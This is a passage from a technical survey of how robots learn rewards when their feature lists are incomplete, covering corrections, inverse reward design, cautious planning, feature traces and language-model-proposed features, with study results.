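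In another study, 12 people corrected a robot arm that learned as they pushed it. When the relevant feature was missing, the arm ended up significantly closer to the desired feature values with the new update than with the ordinary one (p = 0.001). When the feature was on the list, the study found no difference (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new update. The update kept the robot from treating the pushes as evidence of other preferences, though it did not teach the robot the missing one.

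*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to whole demonstrations. The robot uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of many combinations of weights and β. The method fixes the norm of the weights at 1, so that β alone measures how well the features explain the person's behavior.

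If the length-only robot cannot use positive weights, its weight must be −1, and only β can vary. In the kitchen, where the owner takes the shorter path on 88% of trips, the estimate settles at β = 1. At the desk, a single detour multiplies the odds of β = 0 over β = 1 by about 4.2, and after many trips the estimate settles at 0. The robot can then tell that length does not explain the owner's choices at the desk, and keep the correct weight it learned in the kitchen.

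However, a robot that ignores the owner's choices still carries coffee over the laptop, even with the correct weight on length, so stopping to ask the owner is more useful than continuing when the robot's confidence is low.

In the 2020 study, 12 people guided the arm from a shelf to a table in four situations. The three features on the robot's list were movement efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop.

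| What people tried to do | On the list? | Result from single demonstrations | Result from all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right weights for 10 of 12 | Right weights, fairly high confidence |
| Avoid their own body | No | Low confidence in all weights | Even lower confidence |
| Avoid their own body, from a different starting position | No | High confidence in the laptop for some routes, low confidence for others | Low confidence, slightly higher for the laptop |
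| Stay close to the table | Yes | No clear favourite | Right weights, reasonably high confidence |

The method failed in the third situation because some routes that kept away from the person also kept away from the laptop, so the robot confidently attributed those demonstrations to the laptop. The robot made the opposite error in the fourth situation. Its feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every point, so the ideal path dropped to the table immediately, but most people lowered the cup gradually. Low confidence can therefore mean that a listed feature has an unsuitable formula, even when no feature is missing.

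### Listed but untaught features

A feature can be on the list and still get the wrong weight because the demonstrations did not show how much it matters. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who concentrates on keeping a coffee cup upright and avoiding collisions, and so passes a laptop at varying distances. The person wants the cup to stay away from the laptop but finds it difficult to control everything at once.

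Merker and colleagues give each feature its own rationality parameter:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + … + βₖwₖφₖ)

The demonstrations reveal only the products βᵢwᵢ. If the product for the laptop is near 0, the person may not care about the laptop (wᵢ ≈ 0) or may not have been paying attention to it (βᵢ ≈ 0), and the data look the same in both cases.

Bobu and colleagues' confidence estimate may not help here, because a weight of 0 on the laptop can fit the demonstrations well. A missing feature may leave the robot with no weights that fit, but when the demonstrations fail to teach a listed feature, a wrong weight fits and there is no obvious sign that it is wrong.

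Merker and colleagues look for such features by measuring how much each one varies across the demonstrations. People who attend to a feature tend to keep it within a narrow range. A range that is narrow for one feature may be wide for another, so they simulate demonstrators who attend to different subsets of features and record how much each feature typically varies when it is attended to and when it is not. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to find the subset of features that people most probably neglected.

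Irrelevant features vary widely too, so the language model GPT-5.2 first removes those a typical person would not consider necessary for the task. The robot names the remaining doubtful features in a sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When it combines old and new demonstrations, it relies mainly on the new ones for the features it named and on the old ones for the rest.

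In simulation, a demonstrator gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of four relevant features, then up to five more on request. Asking about the features the method identified generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random ones, although the size of the advantage varied. When the demonstrator had neglected height above the table, the robot did well from the start, because paths that were good on the other three features often stayed low too.

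Merker and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people and a real robot arm. The participants knew all four objectives and gave new demonstrations under three conditions. The robot either gave no guidance, first showed the path it currently rated highest, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers scored each learned reward by the quality of the paths it ranked highest, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards. The score rose by an average of 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed a path.

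Most of this advantage seems to come from how the robot combined the demonstrations. When the researchers weighted old and new demonstrations equally, naming the feature lowered the score by 0.017. When they used the special weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. But that weighting is well justified only when the feature is named, because otherwise the robot lacks information about what people were concentrating on. People who saw the robot's path often misidentified the feature it had got wrong. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce workload, and participants did not clearly prefer it.

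### Asking targeted questions

Someone who struggled to demonstrate a feature may struggle again if asked for another demonstration. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues instead have the robot show two paths and ask the person which is better. The robot starts from what it learned about the weights from the demonstrations, but discards what it learned about the neglected features, leaving their weights completely open, and assumes that the weights on irrelevant features are close to 0. It then picks the questions it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, which tend to be about the neglected features. It can also tell the person which features to focus on.

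The researchers compared this with a standard method that starts from the unmodified beliefs, in 20 simulated combinations of scene and neglected features. The new starting beliefs improved the score by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, when the features neglected in the demonstrations were the distance to a person and whether a utensil pointed at that person.

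Twelve people then answered 10 questions in each of two tasks, with and without the new starting beliefs and with and without an explanation. The beliefs and the explanation each improved the learned reward (both p < 0.001), and the gain from using both was larger than the sum of the separate gains (p = 0.002). Explanations reduced the workload participants reported, though participants again showed no significant preference for them.

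Focusing people on one feature can eventually hurt the robot's performance. In the simulations, where an explanation made the person ignore everything else, performance with one neglected feature rose at first and then declined. The person's answers taught the robot about that feature but not how to balance it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the robot learns, but have not tested this.

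In both user studies, the researchers told the robot which feature was the problem, so the results support how it asks questions more than its ability to find the right feature. In simulation, when the robot mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discarded a good estimate of the feature's weight and performed worse until it had enough answers to replace that estimate.

### Gaps that leave no trace

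All these methods depend on what varied in the data. In a kitchen without a laptop, path length explains the owner's choices perfectly, and no analysis of those trips could reveal that the owner minds coffee passing over laptops. The same is true if a laptop is present but every path avoids it, or if the paths that cross it are so long that the owner would never take them.

A missing feature can even raise the robot's confidence. Suppose the laptop is always under the longer of two paths, so that the short path earns −4 and the long one −10. The owner takes the short path on 99.8% of trips. A robot whose only feature is length, with a fixed weight of −1, fits these choices with β = 3, compared with 1 in the kitchen. Its model appears to fit the owner better, but the robot will carry coffee over the laptop as soon as someone moves the laptop under the short path.

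The general problem arises when paths never differ in the missing feature, or when their difference in it is always a fixed multiple of their difference in a listed feature. The listed feature's weight can then absorb the whole effect, unless a restriction such as the bar on positive weights prevents it. The three paths at the desk avoid this problem because the first 2 extra units of length take the mug off the laptop and the next 2 change nothing.

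Measuring variance has a similar weakness. If the laptop was always at the far edge of the workspace, its distance from the arm may have varied little whether or not the person paid attention to it. If the simulated demonstrators faced more varied scenes, the robot could mistake this low variance for careful attention. The language model cannot make up for a missing feature either, because it only evaluates features already on the list.

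Bobu and colleagues add that a robot may mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially if its list of features is long enough to explain almost any single input. They expect that the robot would then need much more input, and more varied input, to rule out every set of weights. Until then, a good fit only means that the listed features were enough to explain the choices the robot observed, and the robot needs some other protection, such as cautious planning, when it enters a new room.

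## Planning cautiously around what the designer forgot

A robot can be careful about something its designer forgot if it knows the conditions for which she wrote its reward. Suppose a designer tests the mug-carrying robot in a kitchen without a laptop. She writes a reward with a weight of −1 on trip length and 0 on passing over a laptop, watches a few trips and is satisfied. Any other laptop weight would have produced the same trips, so the 0 is not evidence that she doesn't mind coffee passing over laptops. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that robots interpret every written reward as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as a definition of it.

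The method resembles inverse reinforcement learning, except that the robot observes a reward function instead of behaviour. It connects the two by assuming that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind.

### From the written reward to the true one

The robot first works out how it would behave in the training environment if it followed the written reward. Call the feature expectations of that behaviour φ̃. A designer with true weights w* would score this behaviour at w* · φ̃, and the method treats her as noisily rational in choosing what to write:

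P(written reward | w*, training environment) ∝ exp(β × w* · φ̃)

Here β measures how well the designer writes rewards. The written weights enter the formula only through the behaviour they produce, so they need not resemble the true weights.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of any candidate weights w:

P(w | written reward, training environment) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the robot's belief before it receives the reward. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Without the division by Z(w), candidate weights that give every behaviour a high score would look probable whatever the designer wrote.

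In the kitchen, suppose the designer could have written a weight of either −1 on length, which would have sent the robot along the path of length 4, or +1, which would have sent it along the path of length 6. The two paths differ by 2 in reward, so with β = 1 the designer writes −1 with probability 0.88 if the true weight is −1 and 0.12 if it is +1. The written reward is as strong evidence for −1 as one observed trip along the shorter path. Adding a laptop weight w₂ to the true reward adds w₂ × 0 to every exponent, so the robot's belief about the laptop does not change.

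The same cancellation happens for any feature whose total does not depend on which reward the designer writes, because its weight contributes an equal factor to the numerator and to every term of Z(w). The robot therefore remains as uncertain as it was under the prior about weights that never affected behaviour in training, while it becomes more confident about those that did.

Computing Z(w) exactly would require the robot to solve a planning problem for every possible written reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it either by using a random sample of rewards or by summing over trajectories instead, as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning does. With the second method, the robot in effect treats the designer as having given it β demonstrations with feature totals φ̃.

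### Planning for the worst case

Uncertainty about a weight doesn't affect a robot's plan if the robot maximises expected reward, because with a linear reward this is the same as planning with the average weights. For example, a robot might have to reach a target on a map with lava, which its training maps did not contain. Each step has a known reward of −1, and the robot draws three possible weights for a lava cell from its posterior: −5, 0 and +5.

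| Path | Steps | Lava cells | Reward if lava is −5 | Reward if lava is 0 | Reward if lava is +5 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 1 | −9 | −4 | +1 | −4 | −9 |
| Long | 7 | 0 | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

A robot that maximises its average reward across the reward functions it considers possible will walk through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the path with the highest worst-case reward, which is the longer path around the lava.

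Training provided no information about lava, so the choice of prior determines how cautious the robot is. If the three samples were −2, 0 and +2, the short path's worst case would be −6 and the robot would cross the lava.

Worst-case planning also depends on which value of a feature counts as zero. Suppose the software subtracts 1 from each path's count of lava cells, so that the short path has a value of 0 and the long path −1. The difference in reward between the paths is the same as before under each sampled weight. But the short path now always earns −4, while the long path earns −2, −7 or −12. The long path's worst case of −12 is lower than −4, so the robot takes the short path through the lava.

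To prevent this, the robot needs a reference point. For each sampled weight, it subtracts the reward of some fixed reference from the reward of every path, which cancels any shift in the features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare three references:

- **The starting state.** The robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain.
- **The average feature totals in training.** The robot falls back on familiar behaviour. If training trips averaged 7 steps without lava, the long path scores 0 under all three weights and the short path scores −2, +3 and +8, so the robot takes the long path wherever the zero lies.
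- **The total reward available.** The robot subtracts the logarithm of the sum of exponentiated rewards over all paths. With only these two paths, the worst case is −2.1 for the short path and −8.0 for the long one, so the robot crosses the lava. Passing up a possible +5 now counts as a loss too.

The training averages worked best in preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, and expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

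The robot can look for the worst case over a whole path or separately at each step. Suppose a path crosses lava and ice, both unfamiliar. One sampled reward gives lava −5 and ice +5, and another gives the reverse. Over the whole path the two terrains cancel out under either sample, but step by step the robot counts −5 for each. The step-by-step method is more pessimistic than any single sampled reward, yet it was substantially more robust in the tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because the number of samples was limited, and planning over whole paths relies on a single sample that penalizes every unfamiliar terrain.

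### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a gridworld in which a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured how often the robot entered lava and compared this rate with that of a robot that took the written reward literally.

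| What describes a cell | How the reward uses it | Result of inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator per terrain, including lava | Weights on the indicators | Reliably avoided lava |
| Terrain indicators from two sensors that always agreed in training | Weights on both sensors' indicators | Mostly avoided cells that looked like the target to only one sensor |
| 50 raw numbers | Linear function of the numbers | Avoided lava about as well as with indicators |
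| 50 raw numbers | Weights on a classifier's labels: dirt, grass or target | Entered lava much more often |

In the last two conditions, the robot had no lava indicator. Each terrain had its own random distribution over the 50 numbers, and the intended rewards were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. To get the linear reward on raw numbers, the researchers fitted a regression to 1,000 examples of these three terrains. Many different sets of 50 weights lead to the same behaviour on familiar terrain but give lava different rewards, because its numbers follow a different pattern. Some of these sets penalise lava heavily, so a robot that plans for the worst case avoids it.

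The classifier had to label each lava cell as dirt, grass or target. A map was fairly likely to contain at least one lava cell labelled as a target, and a literal robot would then head for that cell. The cautious robot still considered linear rewards over the raw numbers, so it had to both find linear weights that reproduced behaviour generated by a nonlinear rule and work out how uncertain those weights were.

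This comparison favours richer inputs over a short list of hand-crafted features, with uncertainty kept over the inputs' weights. A robot can be cautious about something nobody named, provided that its inputs distinguish the new thing from familiar ones and that the true reward is roughly linear in those inputs. A short list of categories can remove that distinction, leaving the robot no basis for uncertainty about the new thing. The richer inputs can include the outputs of a pretrained encoder.

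Raw inputs alone are not enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method would fail if the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values, because probably no linear reward over colours would approximate the true one. Suppose the target is pure yellow, which is equal parts red and green, while grass is pure green and lava pure red. A linear reward that gives the target +1 and grass −0.2 must give lava +1.2, so the robot would prefer lava to the target and would have no uncertainty to make it cautious.

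The experiments are a proof of concept. No human designer took part, and the researchers picked the planning method using preliminary tests on the two indicator conditions. They counted only entries into lava, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score.

That matters because excessive caution is the method's main drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. If the unfamiliar cell in the earlier example were worth +5, the robot would lose 8 in reward by taking the long path. They also note that their model of the designer is simple and does not cover systematic mistakes. They expect asking the designer about uncertain weights to be essential.

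### Asking the designer

In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the robot offers the designer a small set of reward functions and asks which is best. In the paper's example, a woman designs a flight-booking assistant for herself. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She penalises only price and layovers, but the assistant still picks the best flight in training, a $7 nonstop, so she doesn't notice that she forgot overnight flights. The assistant learns that the $7 flight is best, but not why she would reject the others. It then offers her two reward functions, one that would lead it to pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to pick an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which shows that she cares more about avoiding the overnight flight than about saving $2.

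Choosing from a small set reveals preferences between options that the designer would never pick from the full set. In simulations, as few as five small questions, even randomly chosen ones, led to better behaviour in new environments than the original method did. The answers came from a simulated designer, so the results do not show how well people can judge reward functions.

The simulations also confirmed the danger of considering too narrow a set of candidate rewards. When the true reward contained products of features, a robot that considered only linear rewards became confident and still performed badly. A robot that allowed for such products performed well, even though its questions used only linear rewards.

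These questions can't help with lava, as Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge, because they all concern one training environment. If it contains no lava, none of the answers depends on lava's weight. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have the robot propose new environments instead, choosing those in which the designer's revised reward should be most informative. They asked 14 robotics experts to write rewards for a simulated car that had to change lanes. Rewards written for the environments the robot proposed led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than rewards written for random or especially difficult environments. But the robot selects environments from a simulator, so it can't propose lava if the simulator has none.

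He and Dragan also describe what to do when the designer adds a feature later. For every reward she has already written, the robot works out the behaviour that reward produced at the time and measures the new feature on it. If she approved a reward that led the robot to carry the mug over a laptop, her approval becomes evidence about the laptop once the robot has a feature for it.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines questions to the designer with cautious planning while the robot is in use. The robot collects the environments it encounters into batches, asks the designer which of several rewards works best in each environment, and carries its updated beliefs into the next batch. To plan cautiously, it either plans for the worst case or subtracts the variance of the possible rewards from their average. The best balance between reward and certainty came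 from subtracting the variance once.

In one simulation, Liampas introduced new features with each batch. The robot reached optimal performance after about 40 answers, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. The new features were already on the robot's list, with values of 0 in earlier batches, so the test covers unfamiliar features that the robot can measure but not features it cannot express. The cautious robot also tended to stay near its starting point while it was uncertain, a problem Liampas calls "blindness to success". He adds that with a large enough penalty on variance, a robot might prefer a harmful action with a certain reward to a useful one with an uncertain reward.

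### Larger models

Little work from 2025 and 2026 applies inverse reward design itself to large models. The closest research applies similar caution to language models whose rewards are learned from human comparisons. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated reward of each of several answers, then picks the answer with the highest result. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) penalises answers whose learned features are far from those of answers the model gave before reinforcement learning. It uses those earlier answers much like the training averages in Lavaland, as a familiar standard, and treats departures from them as suspect.

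*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a single formula for such caution:

effective reward = −τ × log(average of exp(−R / τ))

The average is over the rewards the system considers possible, and τ controls how cautious it is. As τ approaches 0, the result approaches the worst case, and as τ grows, it approaches the ordinary average. The short path through the lava scores −7.9 at τ = 1 and −4.8 at τ = 10. The long path always scores −7, so the robot avoids the lava at τ = 1 and crosses it at τ = 10.

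Large models may already have learned that lava is dangerous, but they can still move into it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models text versions of small gridworlds without describing the task. On maps where the position of the lava changed, GPT-5-mini averaged about −34, against a maximum of about 40. It identified the lava, but in one run it wrongly inferred that it was in line with a safe gap and moved into a lava cell, a mistake that a more cautious reward would not have corrected.

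None of these methods accounts for which cases the designer of an objective had in mind. Inverse reward design, by contrast, would treat instructions written for a customer-service chatbot as strong evidence of what the designer wants when a customer asks for a refund, but weak evidence of what the designer wants when a customer has a medical emergency.

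## Teaching a machine the feature it lacks

Cautious planning may keep a robot away from a laptop it knows nothing about, but the robot will also avoid harmless things until someone teaches it what matters. The mug's owner could demonstrate the task again, but a demonstration shows what she wants, not which aspect of it she cares about. If she carries the mug around the laptop, the detour fits equally well with her protecting the laptop, liking curved paths, or wanting the mug near the edge of the desk.

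*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the robot ask for a different kind of input that teaches only the missing feature. A 2022 extension by Bobu and colleagues explains why this should need less data than demonstrations do. A demonstration has to teach both what matters and how to trade it off against everything else. It also stays on good paths, so an owner who always avoids the laptop never shows the robot what a bad position looks like. And it only provides evidence about a path's total reward, which the robot must divide among the positions along the path.

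The owner could instead label positions with numbers, such as 0.7 for a mug near the laptop's edge. But the robot would need many labels, and people don't reliably give precise ones. They find it easier to show which way a feature changes.

### Feature traces

A feature trace is a movement along which the feature steadily decreases. To teach closeness to the laptop, the owner holds the arm directly above the laptop, starts recording, and moves the arm away until she is comfortable with the distance. Every state on the trace should have a higher feature value than every later one, so a trace of m states gives m(m − 1)/2 comparisons. A trace of 31 states, the average in the 2022 paper, gives 465 comparisons. They provide much less information than 465 separate judgements because they all come from one movement.

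A neural network learns the feature from these pairs. It takes the raw state s as input and outputs a feature value φ(s). The method assumes that people order any two states according to the Bradley-Terry model, with feature values in place of rewards, so it tolerates an unsteady hand. If P is the probability that this model gives to an ordering, training minimises

L = −Σ log P(earlier above later) − λ Σ [log P(s above s′) + log P(s′ above s)]

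The first sum covers the ordered pairs. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the network values the earlier state 2 higher than the later one, and 2.13 if it values the later state 2 higher. The second sum covers pairs of states that should have equal values, which are the starts of any two traces and the ends of any two traces, and it is smallest when the two values are the same. Without it, one trace could run from 10 down to 9 and another from 3 down to 0, because both are in the right order. The number λ sets how much the equal pairs count. Ten traces of 31 states give 4,650 ordered pairs and 90 equal ones.

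The person can also say that a trace starts or ends partway, for example at 30% of the feature's range. After training, the robot rescales the feature so that its weight is comparable with those of the other features.

The traces need to differ from one another. If the owner always moved the arm left from the laptop, the network could learn "how far right the arm is" instead. Bobu and colleagues therefore moved the arm away in several directions and from several heights. To teach the network what an upright cup is, they started with the cup upside down and turned it upright.

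### Adding the feature to the reward

The robot asks for traces when a person's push gives it low confidence in its existing features. It trains the network, adds the new feature to its list with a weight of 0, and then returns to the push that it could not explain.

The traces teach the robot to measure closeness to the laptop with a new feature, which equals 1 above the laptop and 0 away from it. The robot then learns from the owner's pushes how heavily to penalize that closeness. Suppose it has the correct weight of −1 on length and is taking the direct path when the owner pushes it onto the detour. The robot changes only the weight of the feature that the push affected most, which after a lesson is the new feature. With a step size of 0.5, that weight goes from 0 to −0.5. The direct path then scores −4.5 and the detour −6, so the robot would still cross over the laptop. The detour scores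 higher only once the weight falls below −2, which takes five such pushes.

The 2022 paper adds a version for a robot that starts with no features. A person teaches each feature with a separate set of traces, then gives a few demonstrations. The robot uses these demonstrations to learn the feature weights by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

### Tests with expert teachers

The researchers themselves first taught six features to a seven-joint arm. They compared the learned values with the true ones at 10,000 random positions within the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to teach height above the table and closeness to the laptop. The hardest feature penalised being above either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them. With ten traces, the network learned this feature's general shape but not the details.

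When the network received both positions and orientations, it picked up accidental correlations between them, so the researchers trained each feature on positions alone or orientations alone. Designers who use traces no longer have to write a feature's formula, but they may still have to choose its inputs.

Bobu and colleagues then compared their method with deep inverse reinforcement learning from the raw state. In each of three tasks, the robot had two features, one relevant and one irrelevant, and lacked a third that mattered as much as the relevant one. The deep network also received the known features, and its demonstrations contained more states than the traces did. The reward learned from traces was closer to the true reward for every amount of data tested, from one to ten traces or demonstrations (p < 0.0001), and it produced better paths (p = 0.0001). The deep network did not improve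 consistently with more demonstrations.

Ten demonstrations is little data for a neural network, and the researchers acknowledge that its disadvantage might disappear with more. The true reward was also a weighted sum of exactly the features they taught, which suits a method that learns features first and weights afterwards. The result therefore supports using traces when input is scarce and the teacher knows what is missing.

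### Tests with novices

Twelve people then taught features in an online simulation, because the pandemic prevented a study with the real arm. They were aged 18 to 30, 11 of them were men, and all had a technical background. After practising on one feature, each gave ten traces for height above the table, closeness to the laptop, and closeness to a person. Closeness to the person counted for more in front of them than at their side.

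The novices' features had much smaller errors than untrained networks did (p < 0.0001). Their errors did not differ significantly from the experts' (p = 0.096), but with 12 people this is weak evidence that the two groups taught equally well. Several participants knew what they wanted to show but found it frustrating to drag a three-dimensional arm with a mouse.

The researchers also used the novices' features to learn rewards. The comparison with deep inverse reinforcement learning came out differently depending on how many features the robot lacked:

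| Who taught the features | Features the robot lacked | Accuracy of the reward compared with deep inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, real arm | One | Better |
| Experts, real arm | All, up to three | Better overall, but similar for one simple feature given enough data |
| Novices, simulation | One | Better |
| Novices, simulation | All, up to three | No reliable difference |

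Bobu and colleagues suggest that the combined errors in several noisy features cancelled the advantage of learning them separately. They also point out that the comparison was uneven because the deep network learned from experts' demonstrations on the real arm. But experts also supplied the pushes and demonstrations that set the weights on the novices' features, so the study doesn't show whether a novice could teach a whole reward alone, even with a better interface.

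A badly taught feature can do harm, because the robot will treat it as real. The researchers suggest two checks but tested neither. The robot could see whether it explains the original push more confidently with the new feature, or it could display the feature and let the person reject it.

### Choosing which feature to teach

The trace method assumes that the person knows which feature to teach next. If several are missing and each lesson takes a lot of work, the order matters. Haug and colleagues choose the order with an algorithm called TRGREEDY, which repeatedly teaches whichever available feature lowers the teaching risk most. After each lesson, the learner tries to match the teacher's demonstrations using the features it now has.

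In a row of five cells, a learner that observes only the middle cell has a teaching risk of 1. Teaching it to recognise the fourth cell lowers the risk to 0.95, while teaching it the fifth instead lowers the risk to 0.77. TRGREEDY therefore teaches one end of the row first and then the other, which lowers the risk to 0.45.

The teacher can choose features only from a fixed list. Without this limit, the best lesson would always be the true reward, taught as a single feature, and the risk would fall to 0 at once. For a machine, each item on the list might be a sensor that someone could install.

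On grids with 100 true features and 70 teachable ones, TRGREEDY clearly outperformed teaching features at random. An alternative that simulated the learner's progress after every possible lesson did slightly better, but it took much longer and required knowing the learner's algorithm. TRGREEDY needs only the true weights and a description of what the learner can observe.

Those requirements are still demanding, since people often cannot write down their own weights. The algorithm fits best where an engineer already knows what matters and has to decide which sensors to buy.

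### Learning an extra feature from comparisons

A person who cannot name the missing feature may still be able to say which of two behaviours is better. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) used such comparisons to train an extra feature. The reward model for their simulated car had four hand-crafted features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading along the road and avoiding collisions. They added a fifth, computed by a small neural network, and adjusted the network and all five weights together to predict which of two paths a person would prefer.

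Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions about how the car should drive while another car changed lanes, then 75 more that the researchers used as a test. The extra feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the original four features already predicted best. The best paths for nearly all the drivers were almost identical with only the hand-crafted features, but varied somewhat with the extra feature.

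The new feature was hard to interpret. For one driver, it rewarded driving straight, dropped near the other car and outside the lanes, and was highest just to the left of the other car. Katz and colleagues found that a second learned feature was mostly redundant, because a single network could already combine several aspects of driving. We can therefore learn little about any one aspect from the weight on the learned feature.

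The original list may also have been missing very little. The network received the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its distance from the other car. The hand-crafted features already depended on all of these except distance, and they included a closely related quantity. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from better formulas and combinations. For example, the hand-crafted heading feature fell gradually as the car turned away from the road's direction, while the learned one fell sharply.

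The inputs also limited what the network could learn. Distance is the same whether the other car is ahead or behind, so the network could not tell which it was. When the researchers added an input for whether the gap was growing or shrinking, the feature for one driver showed a preference for being in front, but this did not happen for every driver.

This method requires the least insight from the person, but it needed 100 answers from each driver to learn a feature that applied only to that driver. The questions may also fail to reveal a missing feature, because the researchers generated them by optimising different weights on the hand-crafted features, so two paths that differ in something else appear only by chance.

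### Judgements of similarity

The owner may want coffee kept away from her laptop on most days but accept it nearby when she needs the rest of the table. Her preference changes, but the relevant feature is still distance from the laptop. A robot that learned the feature from her preferences on one day might learn a version that is useless on another.

In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) try to learn features without asking people about their preferences. The robot shows a person three paths and asks which two are most similar. If people judge similarity by the features they care about, the answers reveal those features even when nobody can list them.

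A network turns each path into a list of feature values, and the distance d between two paths is the sum of the squared differences in those values. If a person says that A and B are similar and C is the odd one out, the loss is

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + margin, 0) + max(d(B, A) − d(B, C) + margin, 0)

The network's loss is zero when A and B are closer to each other, by at least the margin, than either is to C.

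Suppose the owner sees the direct path, the detour and the long detour, with lengths 4, 6 and 8, and answers that the two detours are most similar. If length is the robot's only feature, the squared distance from the detour to each of the other paths is 4. With a margin of 1, the loss is 1. Adding a feature that is 1 for paths that cross the laptop and 0 for the others raises the squared distance between the detour and the direct path to 5, and the loss falls to 0. Training on the owner's answer can therefore teach the network to represent the laptop, though she never mentioned it.

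The robot can reuse the learned features for different people and tasks, and learn each reward from ordinary comparisons. In simulation, rewards based on these features generalised better than those based on features learned without human input or from input about whole tasks. A user study also found a significant but much smaller benefit.

Bobu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the interface, which made it hard to analyse the robot's movements. Some participants also struggled to weigh one kind of similarity against another. If two paths share a height and two share a distance from the laptop, a participant has to decide which similarity matters more, so preferences can still affect the answers.

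### Features proposed by a language model

A language model may be able to guess the missing feature from general knowledge. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, built this idea into a method called ALGAE. The person supplies a few demonstrations and a description of the task. The method then works as follows:

1. Fit weights to the current features and find the path that scores best.
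2. Give a language model the demonstration, the robot's path, a description of the scene and the list of known features, and ask for one new feature that explains why the demonstration is better.
3. Ask the model to write code that computes this feature from the raw state.
4. Add the feature, fit the weights again, and repeat if the robot's new path still differs too much from the demonstration.

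In the mug example, the model would see one path that crosses the laptop and another that goes around it. It could then propose distance from the laptop as a feature and write the few lines of code that calculate it. This feature has a name that a person can check, unlike the driving network's output.

Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o and compared ALGAE with two simpler ways of using it. One asked for all potentially relevant features at once, without a pair of paths to compare, and the other also asked for the weights. The table gives the results for a simulated arm after the researchers moved the relevant object, on a scale from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best:

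| Missing feature | ALGAE | All features at once | Features and weights | Learning from the raw state | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Height above table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Upright cup | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Distance from person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

ALGAE had a large advantage for the laptop, but for distance from a person, it had no advantage over the better alternative. These are averages over only three runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The simpler methods suffered because the model proposed many irrelevant features. Filtering the list, as Merker and colleagues did with GPT-5.2, might reduce this problem.

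The researchers also tested a four-legged robot with an arm, using three demonstrations per task. The robot had to stand at the right distance from a watering can, hold the can at the right height above a plant pot, and carry a wet rag without dripping on a textbook. ALGAE's advantage over the method that also asked for weights was larger here, because the rooms contained more irrelevant objects for the model to include.

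The experiments made the guess easier than it would be in many homes. In the coffee task, the prompt described the cup as fragile and likely to slip, and it listed positions only for a laptop and a person. In simulation, ALGAE decided whether to stop by comparing paths on the true features, which a real robot would not have. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could judge the robot's behaviour instead. They also note that the method works only if the model's assumptions agree with what the person wants. For an owner with an unusual preference, the method might produce a sensible feature unrelated to that preference.

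### What people can name or show

In their user study of feature traces, Bobu and colleagues told participants which feature to teach. They acknowledge that they did not test whether people could identify a feature they knew only implicitly. Their method assumes that someone who has just pushed the arm knows what she was correcting, which is plausible when the correction concerns a laptop. But some participants in Merker and colleagues' study misread the robot's path, which suggests that people cannot always tell which feature is at fault.

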